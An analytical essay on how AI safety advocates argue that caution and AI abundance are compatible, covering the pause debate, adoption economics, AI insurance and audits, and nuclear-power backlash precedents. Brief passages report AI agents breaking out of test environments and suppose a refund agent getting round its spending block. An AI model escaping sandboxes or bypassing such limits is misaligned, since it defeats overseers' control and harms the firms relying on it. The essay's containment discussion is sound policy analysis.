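# How safety advocates argue that caution about AI is compatible with abundance

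## The dispute over whether safety slows AI down

Since 2023, most accounts of the dispute over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop have sorted the people who build, fund and regulate it into two camps. Safety advocates want developers and governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI before or while it spreads, through research, rules or slower development. They worry most about misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, and about humans losing control of very capable systems. Accelerationists think developers should build AI as fast as possible under few new rules. The two camps argue mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both usually say they want abundance, the large gain in wealth, health and cheap services that optimists expect from AI.

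Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, adds a third camp, the skeptics, including the scholars Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity and worry more about bias, fraud and corporate concentration than about superintelligence. They matter less here because the dispute over speed has mostly been between the other two camps.

### How the quarrel hardened in 2023

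At the end of 2022, slowing down AI was an unpopular idea even among people who feared the technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that not building a dangerous machine was an option worth considering, an idea that people around her usually dismissed with "of course not".

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety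 protocols, which independent auditors would then check.

The pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) requested was narrower than its reputation suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says it would bind only the few companies able to train the models it covered, and would not affect other research or systems already on the market. The letter closed by hoping for abundance, a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. But the institute's examples of technologies on which society had "hit pause" were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous), so a reader could fairly conclude that a pause is for technologies people don't want.

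In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind signed it. The reaction against such warnings was already known as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a history of the accelerationist movement, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, had announced it in May 2022. The name was a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement to do as much good as possible, whose members had long championed AI safety. E/acc supporters called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

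However, Verdon and his pseudonymous e/acc co-founder Bayeslord did not reject safety work as such. Both said repeatedly that they supported alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". They objected to fear as the main guide for technology, and to the people they suspected of using that fear to gain power. The original dispute was therefore over speed and control, and the two sides agreed more about the engineering than one would expect from the slogans.

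The common ground got little attention. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he listed "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Fortune (2023) collected posts from that weekend in which accelerationists blamed "doomers" for a failed coup and advised founders to pick e/acc-friendly boards. The directors' exact reasons were still unclear when The Independent later covered the affair as a clash between growth and safety. By December a primer for general readers, Newsio's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* (2023), placed everyone on a single line from people who embraced AI's rapid pace to people who wanted it slower,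 which left no obvious place for someone who wanted both quick deployment and a great deal of testing.

Accelerationists had some reason to associate safety with slowing down. The safety advocates' most famous demand was for a delay, and testing does take time. Some advocates still want a delay above everything else, while others resent the association. In Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, the investors behind a safety fund complain that technologists dismiss anyone who raises the subject of safety as a "decel" and an enemy of progress.

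In September 2026 several heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown themselves, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company would delay the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had forced the delay. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because its benefits are so great. Lifland (2026) disagrees with that statement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, because his group wants a pause followed by an international slowdown like the one in its own scenario, AI 2040: Plan A.

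### What reframing means

Amodei delayed a model but cited AI's benefits as a reason against stopping AI development, a combination that would have been hard to classify in 2023. Many safety advocates now argue similarly, still calling for caution but giving a different reason for it.

A safety-as-enabler argument holds that safety measures increase the benefits people get from a technology as well as reducing its harms. The older reason for demanding that outside experts test a frontier model before its release is that the model might help someone make a pathogen. A safety-as-enabler argument for the same test could be that hospitals will buy a tested model and refuse an untested one (adoption), that a scandal would frighten off investors (growth), that unreliable American models would lose customers to China (national strength), or that finding out why a model fails teaches engineers to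 build a better one (invention).

Within days of publishing its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that pausing can speed up progress. As a precedent, its staff cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments over safety fears, and at the conference they prohibited certain work and designed rules for the rest. The staff wrote that "huge progress in biotechnology" followed, and that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and so "accelerate progress". Rao (2026) makes the same point in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

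Advocates who want the test because of pathogens have to show that the danger is real and that the test would catch it. The newer argument, that hospitals will buy more AI if it is tested, depends on a prediction about hospitals. If that prediction is wrong, advocates lose that reason for the test, however dangerous the model is.

### Berger and Oehlsen on funding both

*Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, explains why they see no contradiction between the two goals. In 2025 Berger was chief executive and Oehlsen president of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which reports directing more than $1 billion that year. It pays for faster science and economic growth and also for protection against catastrophes from AI and biotechnology. Berger and Oehlsen have an obvious interest in finding these goals compatible, but they know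 the literature on both and list the problems with their own view.

They start from a high estimate of what progress is worth, citing a calculation by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. They then borrow an idea that Jason Crawford, a writer on the study of progress, had sketched in *Draft for comment*. He treats safety as part of progress, one of the ways a technology improves, like speed or cost. That is a sensible way to use the word, but it doesn't settle much, because Crawford says safer technology is better "all else being equal", and the dispute is about whether all else stays equal.

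Their causal claims are more convincing. A large enough catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, would end the progress everyone wants, so some minimum of safety has to come first. Neglecting safety can also turn the public against a technology. Their example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which, they write, no new American plant came online for 30 years. This is an overstatement, since utilities finished and opened many reactors already under construction. Safety work can also make the product itself better. They count safety gains as a key part of the recent progress in self-driving cars. Technological progress can improve safety too, as when cheap high-throughput gene sequencing made it feasible to search wastewater for unknown pathogens.

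The essay also lists ways that safety and progress can conflict. Safety worries can go too far, as Berger and Oehlsen think they have with nuclear energy, and extreme worries feed resistance to vaccines and genetically modified crops. Rules that began well can also become outdated. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, arose after serious abuses and have helped prevent more, but they now delay low-risk studies for months. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 was a response to pollution but now delays clean-energy projects.

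Market pressure creates the most awkward tension for safety-as-enabler arguments. Chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer, but no single company or country had a reason to stop making them alone, so governments had to act. Berger and Oehlsen see the same pattern in AI companies' information security, because researchers who spend time on it have less time to make models more capable. Their case for philanthropy rests on the fact that safety is often unprofitable for the firm that provides it. They call the reduction of catastrophic AI risk a public good, with benefits spread so widely that no company has enough reason to pay for it. A safety measure can therefore increase abundance for society and still be a loss for the company that adopts it.

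The last and deepest tension is that nobody knows in advance what a discovery will make possible, and the same knowledge often leads to both cures and weapons. Berger and Oehlsen take this point from the scientist Michael Nielsen, whose example is quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine and materials science and also to nuclear weapons. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) adds that he thinks even a perfectly obedient superintelligent system would be dangerous in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult, because the danger comes from the power the system confers. If he is right, engineering each product well will not be enough to make AI safe.

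Berger and Oehlsen don't claim to resolve this dispute. They describe a report by their colleague Matt Clancy, which found that the benefits of science far outweigh the forecast costs if tail risks (unlikely but enormous disasters) are excluded, but they see no principled reason to exclude them. Their own grants for improving how science works might speed up dangerous biology, so they reserve about 20% of that portfolio for projects that help biosecurity. They believe this makes the whole portfolio a net gain for biosecurity, though the 20% figure is a judgement for which they offer no calculation.

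They expect the median outcome from AI to be good, probably very good, but spend most of their effort on the worst cases, which markets neglect. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, they call themselves "typically skeptical" of regulation that would do little about those cases.

### Compatible, necessary or better

Safety advocates often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength, and Berger and Oehlsen make all three at some point. The compatibility claim is that a society can have both safety and abundance. The precondition claim is that there will be no abundance, or none that lasts, without safety. The addition claim is that a society gets more abundance with a given safety measure than without it.

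Suppose a town pool draws 300 swimmers a day one summer with no lifeguard. The next summer the council hires one, raises the ticket price a little to cover the wages, and draws 320 a day. The compatibility claim holds, since the pool is both guarded and busy. The precondition claim looks false, since 300 people a day came when there was no lifeguard. The addition claim is unproven, because the extra 20 swimmers might have come anyway. If the second summer was hotter, and the unguarded pool in the next town went from 300 to 340, the lifeguard and the higher ticket price may well have kept some swimmers away.

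UA.News reports that Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. This is decent evidence that caution doesn't ruin a company, but weak evidence that caution made Anthropic richer, because nobody can observe how a less cautious Anthropic would have done.

Safety advocates worry most about an accident that ends the benefits of AI permanently. Suppose a pool operates without a lifeguard for two summers, then a child drowns in the third and the council closes the pool for good. A lifeguard would have been a precondition of every later summer, but the earlier attendance figures would not have shown this. A few good years therefore neither refute nor support the claim that safety is a precondition of abundance, so anyone who makes it has to argue from the likelihood and size of the accident.

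The amount of safety also matters. One lifeguard might bring nervous parents to a pool, while requiring every swimmer to show a doctor's certificate would empty it. The addition claim is always about a particular measure at a particular strength, so Berger and Oehlsen can praise safer cars and complain about review boards without contradicting themselves.

Safety advocates have offered six causal routes from safety to abundance, and any one of them could hold while the others fail:

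- People and firms use a technology more when they have reason to trust it, so tests and safeguards speed up its adoption.
- One bad accident can set off a backlash, a loss of public support that brings restrictive rules, lost customers or lost investment, and can stall a whole industry for years.
- Clear safety rules can build a market, because buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves will buy it once someone competent has checked it.
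- Alignment research makes models more useful, so the "alignment tax", the capability, money or time that developers lose by aligning a system, is small or even negative.
- Secure and reliable AI helps the United States in its contest with China, where reckless AI would squander an American lead.
- Governments and investors can speed up the technologies that protect people, a programme called defensive acceleration, so that defence stays ahead of attack without a general slowdown.

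## Trust and reliability as a condition of adoption

Advocates who say that trust speeds up adoption point out that buyers don't know how often an AI system will fail. They can't learn this from a demonstration, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate. If a failure would be expensive, a sensible buyer waits for evidence about the risk, such as independent tests, a long record with other customers, or a guarantee from someone who will pay for the damage. Supplying that evidence brings the purchase forward, so on this view spending on safety leads to sales.

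### When it pays to delegate

Suppose a company is thinking of handing its refund requests to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. Each request the agent handles correctly is worth $20 to the company, and each one it gets wrong costs $2,000. If the agent errs on a share p of the requests, the company's average gain per request is

20 × (1 − p) − 2,000 × p = 20 − 2,020p

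which is positive only if p is below 20/2,020, or about 1%. An agent with a 5% error rate would look good in a demonstration, since it gets 19 requests in 20 right, but it would lose the company $81 a request. At 0.5% the company gains about $10 a request.

If the company doesn't know the error rate and thinks 5% and 0.5% equally likely, it has to plan for an average of 2.75%. At that rate it expects to lose about $36 a request, so it declines to use the agent. If the true rate was 0.5%, the company has turned down $10 a request because nobody could show it that the agent was good. A free test that revealed the true rate would be worth about $5 a request on average, even though it wouldn't improve the agent, because half the time the company would learn that the agent is good and use it.

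How much testing a buyer needs depends on the cost of a failure. For a task worth $20, the table below gives the break-even error rate and the number of trials in a row that an agent must get right before the buyer can be fairly sure it beats that rate. (An agent exactly at the break-even rate would get through that many trials without a mistake only one time in 20.)

| Cost of a failure | Break-even error rate | Flawless trials needed |
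| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 50% | 5 |
| $200 | about 9% | 32 |
| $2,000 | about 1% | about 300 |
| $20,000 | about 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Someone who wants help drafting an email can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot is good enough, but the refund company can't. Its task is harder than the table suggests, because even an agent with a 0.5% error rate would probably make at least one mistake in 300 trials. The company would need a longer test that allows for a few errors, which it may not have the staff to run. Auditors and insurers hope to fill this gap.

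### Insurance and audits as the missing guarantee

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that wants to sell this missing guarantee. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC offers a safety standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits in which testers try to make an agent leak data or invent facts, and liability policies whose price depends on how safe the agent proves. A policy might pay out if a sales agent exposed customers' personal details, or if a finance assistant misquoted tax information. The audit firm Schellman (2026) collects evidence for the certificate, while AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the voice-AI firm ElevenLabs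 became the first company to go live with a policy, in February 2026, after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

In the refund example, an insurer who knows that the agent errs 0.5% of the time expects to pay out $10 a request and might charge $12. The company then keeps about $8 a request and no longer risks large losses in a bad month. If the agent errs 5% of the time, the insurer expects to pay out $100 a request, and nobody will pay that much to insure a $20 task. Insurance can't make a bad agent worth using, but buyers can judge from its price how reliable an agent is. Neely (2026) writes that "the premium becomes the audit" in *AIUC $40m*, a note on AIUC's latest fundraising.

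The insurer still has to learn the agent's error rate. Five thousand trials are easily enough to distinguish an agent that errs 0.5% of the time from one that errs 5% of the time, provided the trials resemble the work. AIUC's scenarios are adversarial, designed to provoke failures, so an agent's score on them is not the share of ordinary refund requests it will get wrong. Insurers would normally learn that share from years of claims, but agents are too new to have produced many.

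Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to submit. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and AIUC says in its announcement about ElevenLabs that the cover comes from unnamed "leading insurers".

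*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, raises a similar worry about several proposed American schemes in which AI developers would choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. LawAI would rather make insurance mandatory, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong.

AIUC's supporters cite historical examples. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752, insurers later backed the laboratories (now called UL) that test electrical appliances, and in the 20th century they crash-tested cars. AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* claims that "each time, insurance has made bold progress possible". The examples show that insurers can raise safety standards, but not that they sped up adoption. Americans were buying millions of cars a year decades before insurers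 crash-tested any. The supporters also disagree about what Franklin proved. Trout, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, holds that he solved the city's fire problem through market incentives, without regulation. Kvist, in an interview for Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, credits the insurer with giving rise to building codes, which are a form of regulation, and formal inspections.

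### Insurers who would rather not

Many companies that use AI already have some insurance for it without having asked, because ordinary liability policies rarely mention AI and so may well pay for harm it causes. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent policies don't price AI separately, so buyers can't learn from them which agents are safe.

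Insurers are now preparing to end this arrangement. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though they have applied few so far. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

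Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands of claims at once. Their usual method assumes that losses are independent, so that one customer's fire doesn't make another's more likely. But most companies' agents run on models from a handful of developers, and a single fault in one model could harm all the companies that use it at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but AI Central describes correlated losses as a risk the industry cannot price.

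Where insurers do sell cover for AI, it has low limits or broad exclusions. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Neely reports AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage, which is four times that limit. If a job worth $20 could do that much damage, the break-even error rate would be one in 10 million, and no buyer could run enough trials to check it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest AI companies want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems, which the customer cannot explain, and this could rule out nearly any product built on a frontier model.

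People who price risks for a living are struggling to price this one, which supports the first step of the trust argument. But businesses kept adopting AI without the guarantee, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

### What firms and people give as their reasons

If fear of failure were the main reason firms don't use AI, one would expect them to say so in surveys. The best data come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a nationally representative survey that the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra set of AI questions asked between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

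The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the state's answers to the same questions. Among businesses with no plans to adopt AI, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable" to what they do, followed by not knowing what AI could do. Neither reason resembles the nervousness of the buyer in the refund example. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, adds that relevance mattered more than cost.

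The survey covers one state and gives a barber's shop the same weight as a hospital chain. Firms that have never considered buying an agent can't report being afraid of one, and the answer "We don't know what it can do" is close to the ignorance that the trust argument describes. The survey is therefore evidence against lack of trust being the main barrier for the typical small firm, but it doesn't show whether it is the main barrier for a bank.

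The evidence for large companies is weaker. Kvist told Goldman that when Nat Friedman, an AIUC investor, launched the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, all his customers were wary of its intellectual-property risks. AIUC also claims that more than 95% of companies' AI pilots never reach deployment, with legal and security concerns as the main barriers, but it gives no source for the figure and sells a remedy for those concerns.

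Another test is whether firms back out of plans to use AI. Economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use, TechInformed reports. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. Last-minute doubts or ordinary over-optimism could explain that shortfall. By the end of 2025 the shortfall had disappeared. Just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

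Many people say they distrust AI but use it anyway. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Use has kept growing since. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months.

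These figures probably do refute the claim that trust is a precondition for adoption, at least for most of what people do with AI today. Someone who doubts a chatbot can still ask it for a recipe and ignore a bad answer. Because a mistake wastes only a minute, an error rate of 20% or 30% is tolerable and no auditor is necessary. But the figures don't show what the same people would do with AI if they trusted it more. For example, someone may use a chatbot every day but refuse to give it access to a bank account.

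### Hospitals, where mistakes cost more

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from diffusion, the stage at which organisations change how they work to use those products. In safety-critical work, where mistakes can do serious harm, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do. According to Prospect, they have studied hospital tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and these often fail in real wards. Self-driving cars have taken longer than people expected because roads present so many unusual situations. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that diffusion in safety-critical fields is slow but rejects the idea that AI is "normal".

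Safety advocates can read this as support. If unreliability is slowing adoption in hospitals, more reliable tools and better evidence should speed it up. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also blame institutional, organisational and regulatory limits, and a new testing requirement could ease the reliability problem while adding to those limits. In slides on the essay, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the product built on it is useful. A hospital would need evidence from wards like its own, which is slow and expensive to collect.

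Hospitals sometimes adopt AI tools without waiting for evidence that they work. About 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's sepsis tool since 2017, although the Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed it, and researchers later found that it performed poorly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* uses this example to argue for closer monitoring. The example also complicates the argument that adoption depends on trust, because these buyers were too trusting and a proper test beforehand would have reduced adoption. An advocate could fairly answer that the goal is better health rather than adoption, and that a sepsis alarm that misses patients doesn't improve anyone's health, however many hospitals install it.

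Some kinds of AI are already common in hospitals. ICCN's *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter for intensive-care staff, reports that the hospital group CommonSpirit runs about 250 AI tools, and that Kaiser Permanente uses AI "scribes", which write up a doctor's conversation with a patient, in 40 hospitals. A doctor can read a scribe's note before anyone acts on it, and this kind of check can make an unreliable tool profitable. If the company using the refund agent with the 5% error rate adds a clerk who costs $5 a request and catches nine mistakes in ten, it earns $19 a request from correct work, pays $5 for the clerk and loses $10 on the mistakes that slip through. It now gains $4 a request instead of losing $81, even though the agent is no more reliable.

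National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers which insurance policies might cover a hypothetical error in a scribe's note. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, ordinary malpractice cover should apply. If the software passed the note straight into a prescription order, it's unclear whether the doctor's policy would pay.

The claim that adoption depends on trust and reliability holds best for tasks like automatic prescription, where a mistake does many times more harm than a success does good and nobody can catch it in time. Such tasks are a small part of what people use AI for now, but a much larger part of the abundance that optimists expect, because agents save the most labour when nobody has to watch them.

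### The version for developing countries

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) apply the precondition claim to whole economies in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. Governments in the Global Majority, the mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries where most people live, face pressure to adopt AI quickly and catch up. Wiaterek and her colleagues argue that safety and security are the conditions for lasting innovation. In a companion paper, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the supposed trade-off between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy".

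Wiaterek and her colleagues use M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone, as their main example. They credit its success to strong security and the backing of established institutions, which reassured users. This is plausible, but they don't compare M-PESA with a similar service that had weaker security and failed, so the example can't show how much security contributed. They also concede that public trust in AI is already high in emerging economies, which suggests that a lack of trust isn't what holds adoption back there. The Melbourne survey likewise found that roughly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against two in five in advanced ones. Wiaterek and her colleagues still say that stronger safety rules could speed up adoption further and would attract foreign investors, who like predictable rules.

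Their evidence on the cost of failure is stronger. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock computer systems and demand payment, targeted more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual output. (Their figure for the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021, 10% of GDP or $4.12 billion, must be wrong, because Africa's combined output is in the trillions of dollars.) A country with small reserves suffers more from the same accident, so it should demand a lower error rate. But a success may also be worth more there. If the alternative to an AI diagnosis is no diagnosis, the $20 task might be worth $200, and the break-even error rate rises from 1% to 9%. Whether poorer countries should be more or less cautious than rich ones depends on which effect is larger, and that probably differs between running a power grid and advising a farmer.

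### Containing a system instead of trusting it

In October 2026, after a year in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of test environments, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies shouldn't rely on trusting a model at all. The year before, he had instead said that "real trust" had to be "baked in" before anyone compared AI with a new species, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft boss Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. He already wanted guarantees then that an agent would stay inside its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In the new post, he tells companies to treat powerful models as "insider risks", like employees with access to important systems who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He wrote that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the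 least", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An ‘Insider Risk’*.

Satya Nadella argues that companies should assume from the start that a frontier model is compromised, because engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code and nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. He says companies should keep the model's permissions in software that it can't alter, keep tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and make sure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that is allowed to recommend a transaction but not to execute it. Microsoft sells software in which companies run agents, so it stands to gain if buyers look for safety in the surrounding system rather than in the model.

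Nadella's proposal still treats safety as an enabler, since he wants companies to keep deploying these systems. Testing measures how often the refund company's agent fails, while containment limits what each failure can cost. If the company's software blocks any refund that could lose more than $100, the break-even error rate rises from 1% to about 17%, and the agent with the 5% error rate earns $14 a request without a clerk. The company no longer needs to know the error rate precisely, only that it is below about 17%.

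A company using the agent needs to know how often the block fails. Suppose that on one request in 1,000 the agent gets round it and does $50,000 of damage. That costs an average of $50 a request, which turns the $14 gain into a $36 loss. A rule that blocks large refunds is much simpler to test than a language model, which is the best reason to prefer Nadella's approach. But an ordinary test of the rule would not include an agent trying to get round it.

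## Nuclear power as a warning that one accident can stall an industry

When a refund agent bypasses its spending block, the company that deployed it bears the loss. Some accidents also hurt uninvolved companies, because customers, voters and regulators turn against the whole industry. Safety advocates who warn of this kind of backlash usually start with the example of nuclear power.

### The fear of an AI Chernobyl

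In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this argument to the Trump administration as it drafted a plan to keep American AI dominant. According to *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), more than half of Americans wanted more nuclear power in the early 1970s. Support fell after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds of the public opposed building more. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries became more than 90% less likely to build reactors after the much deadlier Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

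In the full version, which Just Security published, CNAS predicts that one large AI disaster, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, could bring restrictive rules that delay new drugs and let China overtake the United States. CNAS already considers the European Union's rules too heavy. To avoid heavy regulation later, it asks for measures now that would place little burden on AI companies: a government institute that can test advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and an agreed plan for emergencies.

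Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, prefers the example of the Hindenburg, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. He told the Guardian that companies are releasing AI tools before they understand the flaws (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*). The disasters he imagines include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that ruins a major company, according to Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. Wooldridge says that after the Hindenburg the airship was "a dead technology". But the crash of the American airship Akron had killed 73 people four years earlier without ending the business, and by 1939 aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic much faster. The fire probably ended the airship business a few years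 before aeroplanes would have. An industry is easier to abandon when a good substitute is nearly ready, and AI has no obvious substitute.

By March 2026 AI executives were themselves worried about a Chernobyl-style event, according to reporting by The Economist that Futurism summarises. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, told NDTV of a chief executive who considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell repeated the story in an interview described in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, adding that the executive thought the alternative was for government to do nothing until something bigger and irreversible happened. The executive is unnamed, so nobody can check the story. If it's accurate, the executive sees the rules that would follow a disaster as the one good thing about it, while CNAS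 fears a disaster partly because of those rules.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes let cooling water escape from the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation got out. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), a working paper that attributes the industry's decline to the accident, reports that people nearby received an average dose smaller than two days of natural background radiation. The highest dose outside the plant was about the same as two mammograms, and official investigators found no injuries.

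Public reaction was out of proportion to this harm. Earlier American reactor accidents had killed workers but attracted much less attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and the company that covers it up, had opened less than two weeks before this accident. The plant's spokesmen then gave reassurances that they had to withdraw, so the company began to resemble the one in the film. Support for building new plants fell from about 60% to about 45%.

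This makes the warning to AI companies both more alarming and less useful. A fairly harmless accident could cause a backlash if it happens at a bad moment and people already distrust the companies. But the tests most safety advocates want, which are designed to prevent mass deaths, might not catch the embarrassing failure that turns the public against AI. Public opinion can also worsen without an accident. Fortune (2026) cites two polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, more than opposed a nuclear plant, and a third in which 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

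### Orders, cancellations and delays

After the accident, a commission appointed by President Carter criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and the NRC stopped issuing construction permits. The shares of cancellations below come from *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), and the other figures come from Poberejsky and Gex.

| United States | Before the accident | After the accident |
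| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction permits | About 11 a year from the mid-1960s, with a peak of 23 in 1974 | None until 2012 |
| Share of all cancellations, 1960–2010 | 40% | 60% |
| Reactors cancelled during construction | 3 | 32 between 1980 and 1984 alone |

Orders for new American reactors had nearly stopped before Three Mile Island, although the row on permits makes the accident look decisive. Utilities order reactors years before they receive permits. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1973, only a handful a year from 1975, and none after 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The cause of the decline was therefore already present five years before the accident.

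Poberejsky and Gex reply, with good reason, that the kind of cancellation changed. Most of the early cancellations were of reactors that existed only on paper, which are cheap to drop. Abandoning a half-built reactor means writing off the concrete and steel already in the ground. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, utilities finished 52 and gave up on 42. Conditions clearly got worse for utilities around 1980, but how much of that was due to the accident remains an open question.

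Utilities had other reasons to give up on reactors. One was that Americans were buying much less electricity than planners had expected. In 1974 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 500 would have been enough to cover American consumption. Utilities that had ordered plants to meet the expected demand would have wanted to cancel some of them even without any accidents.

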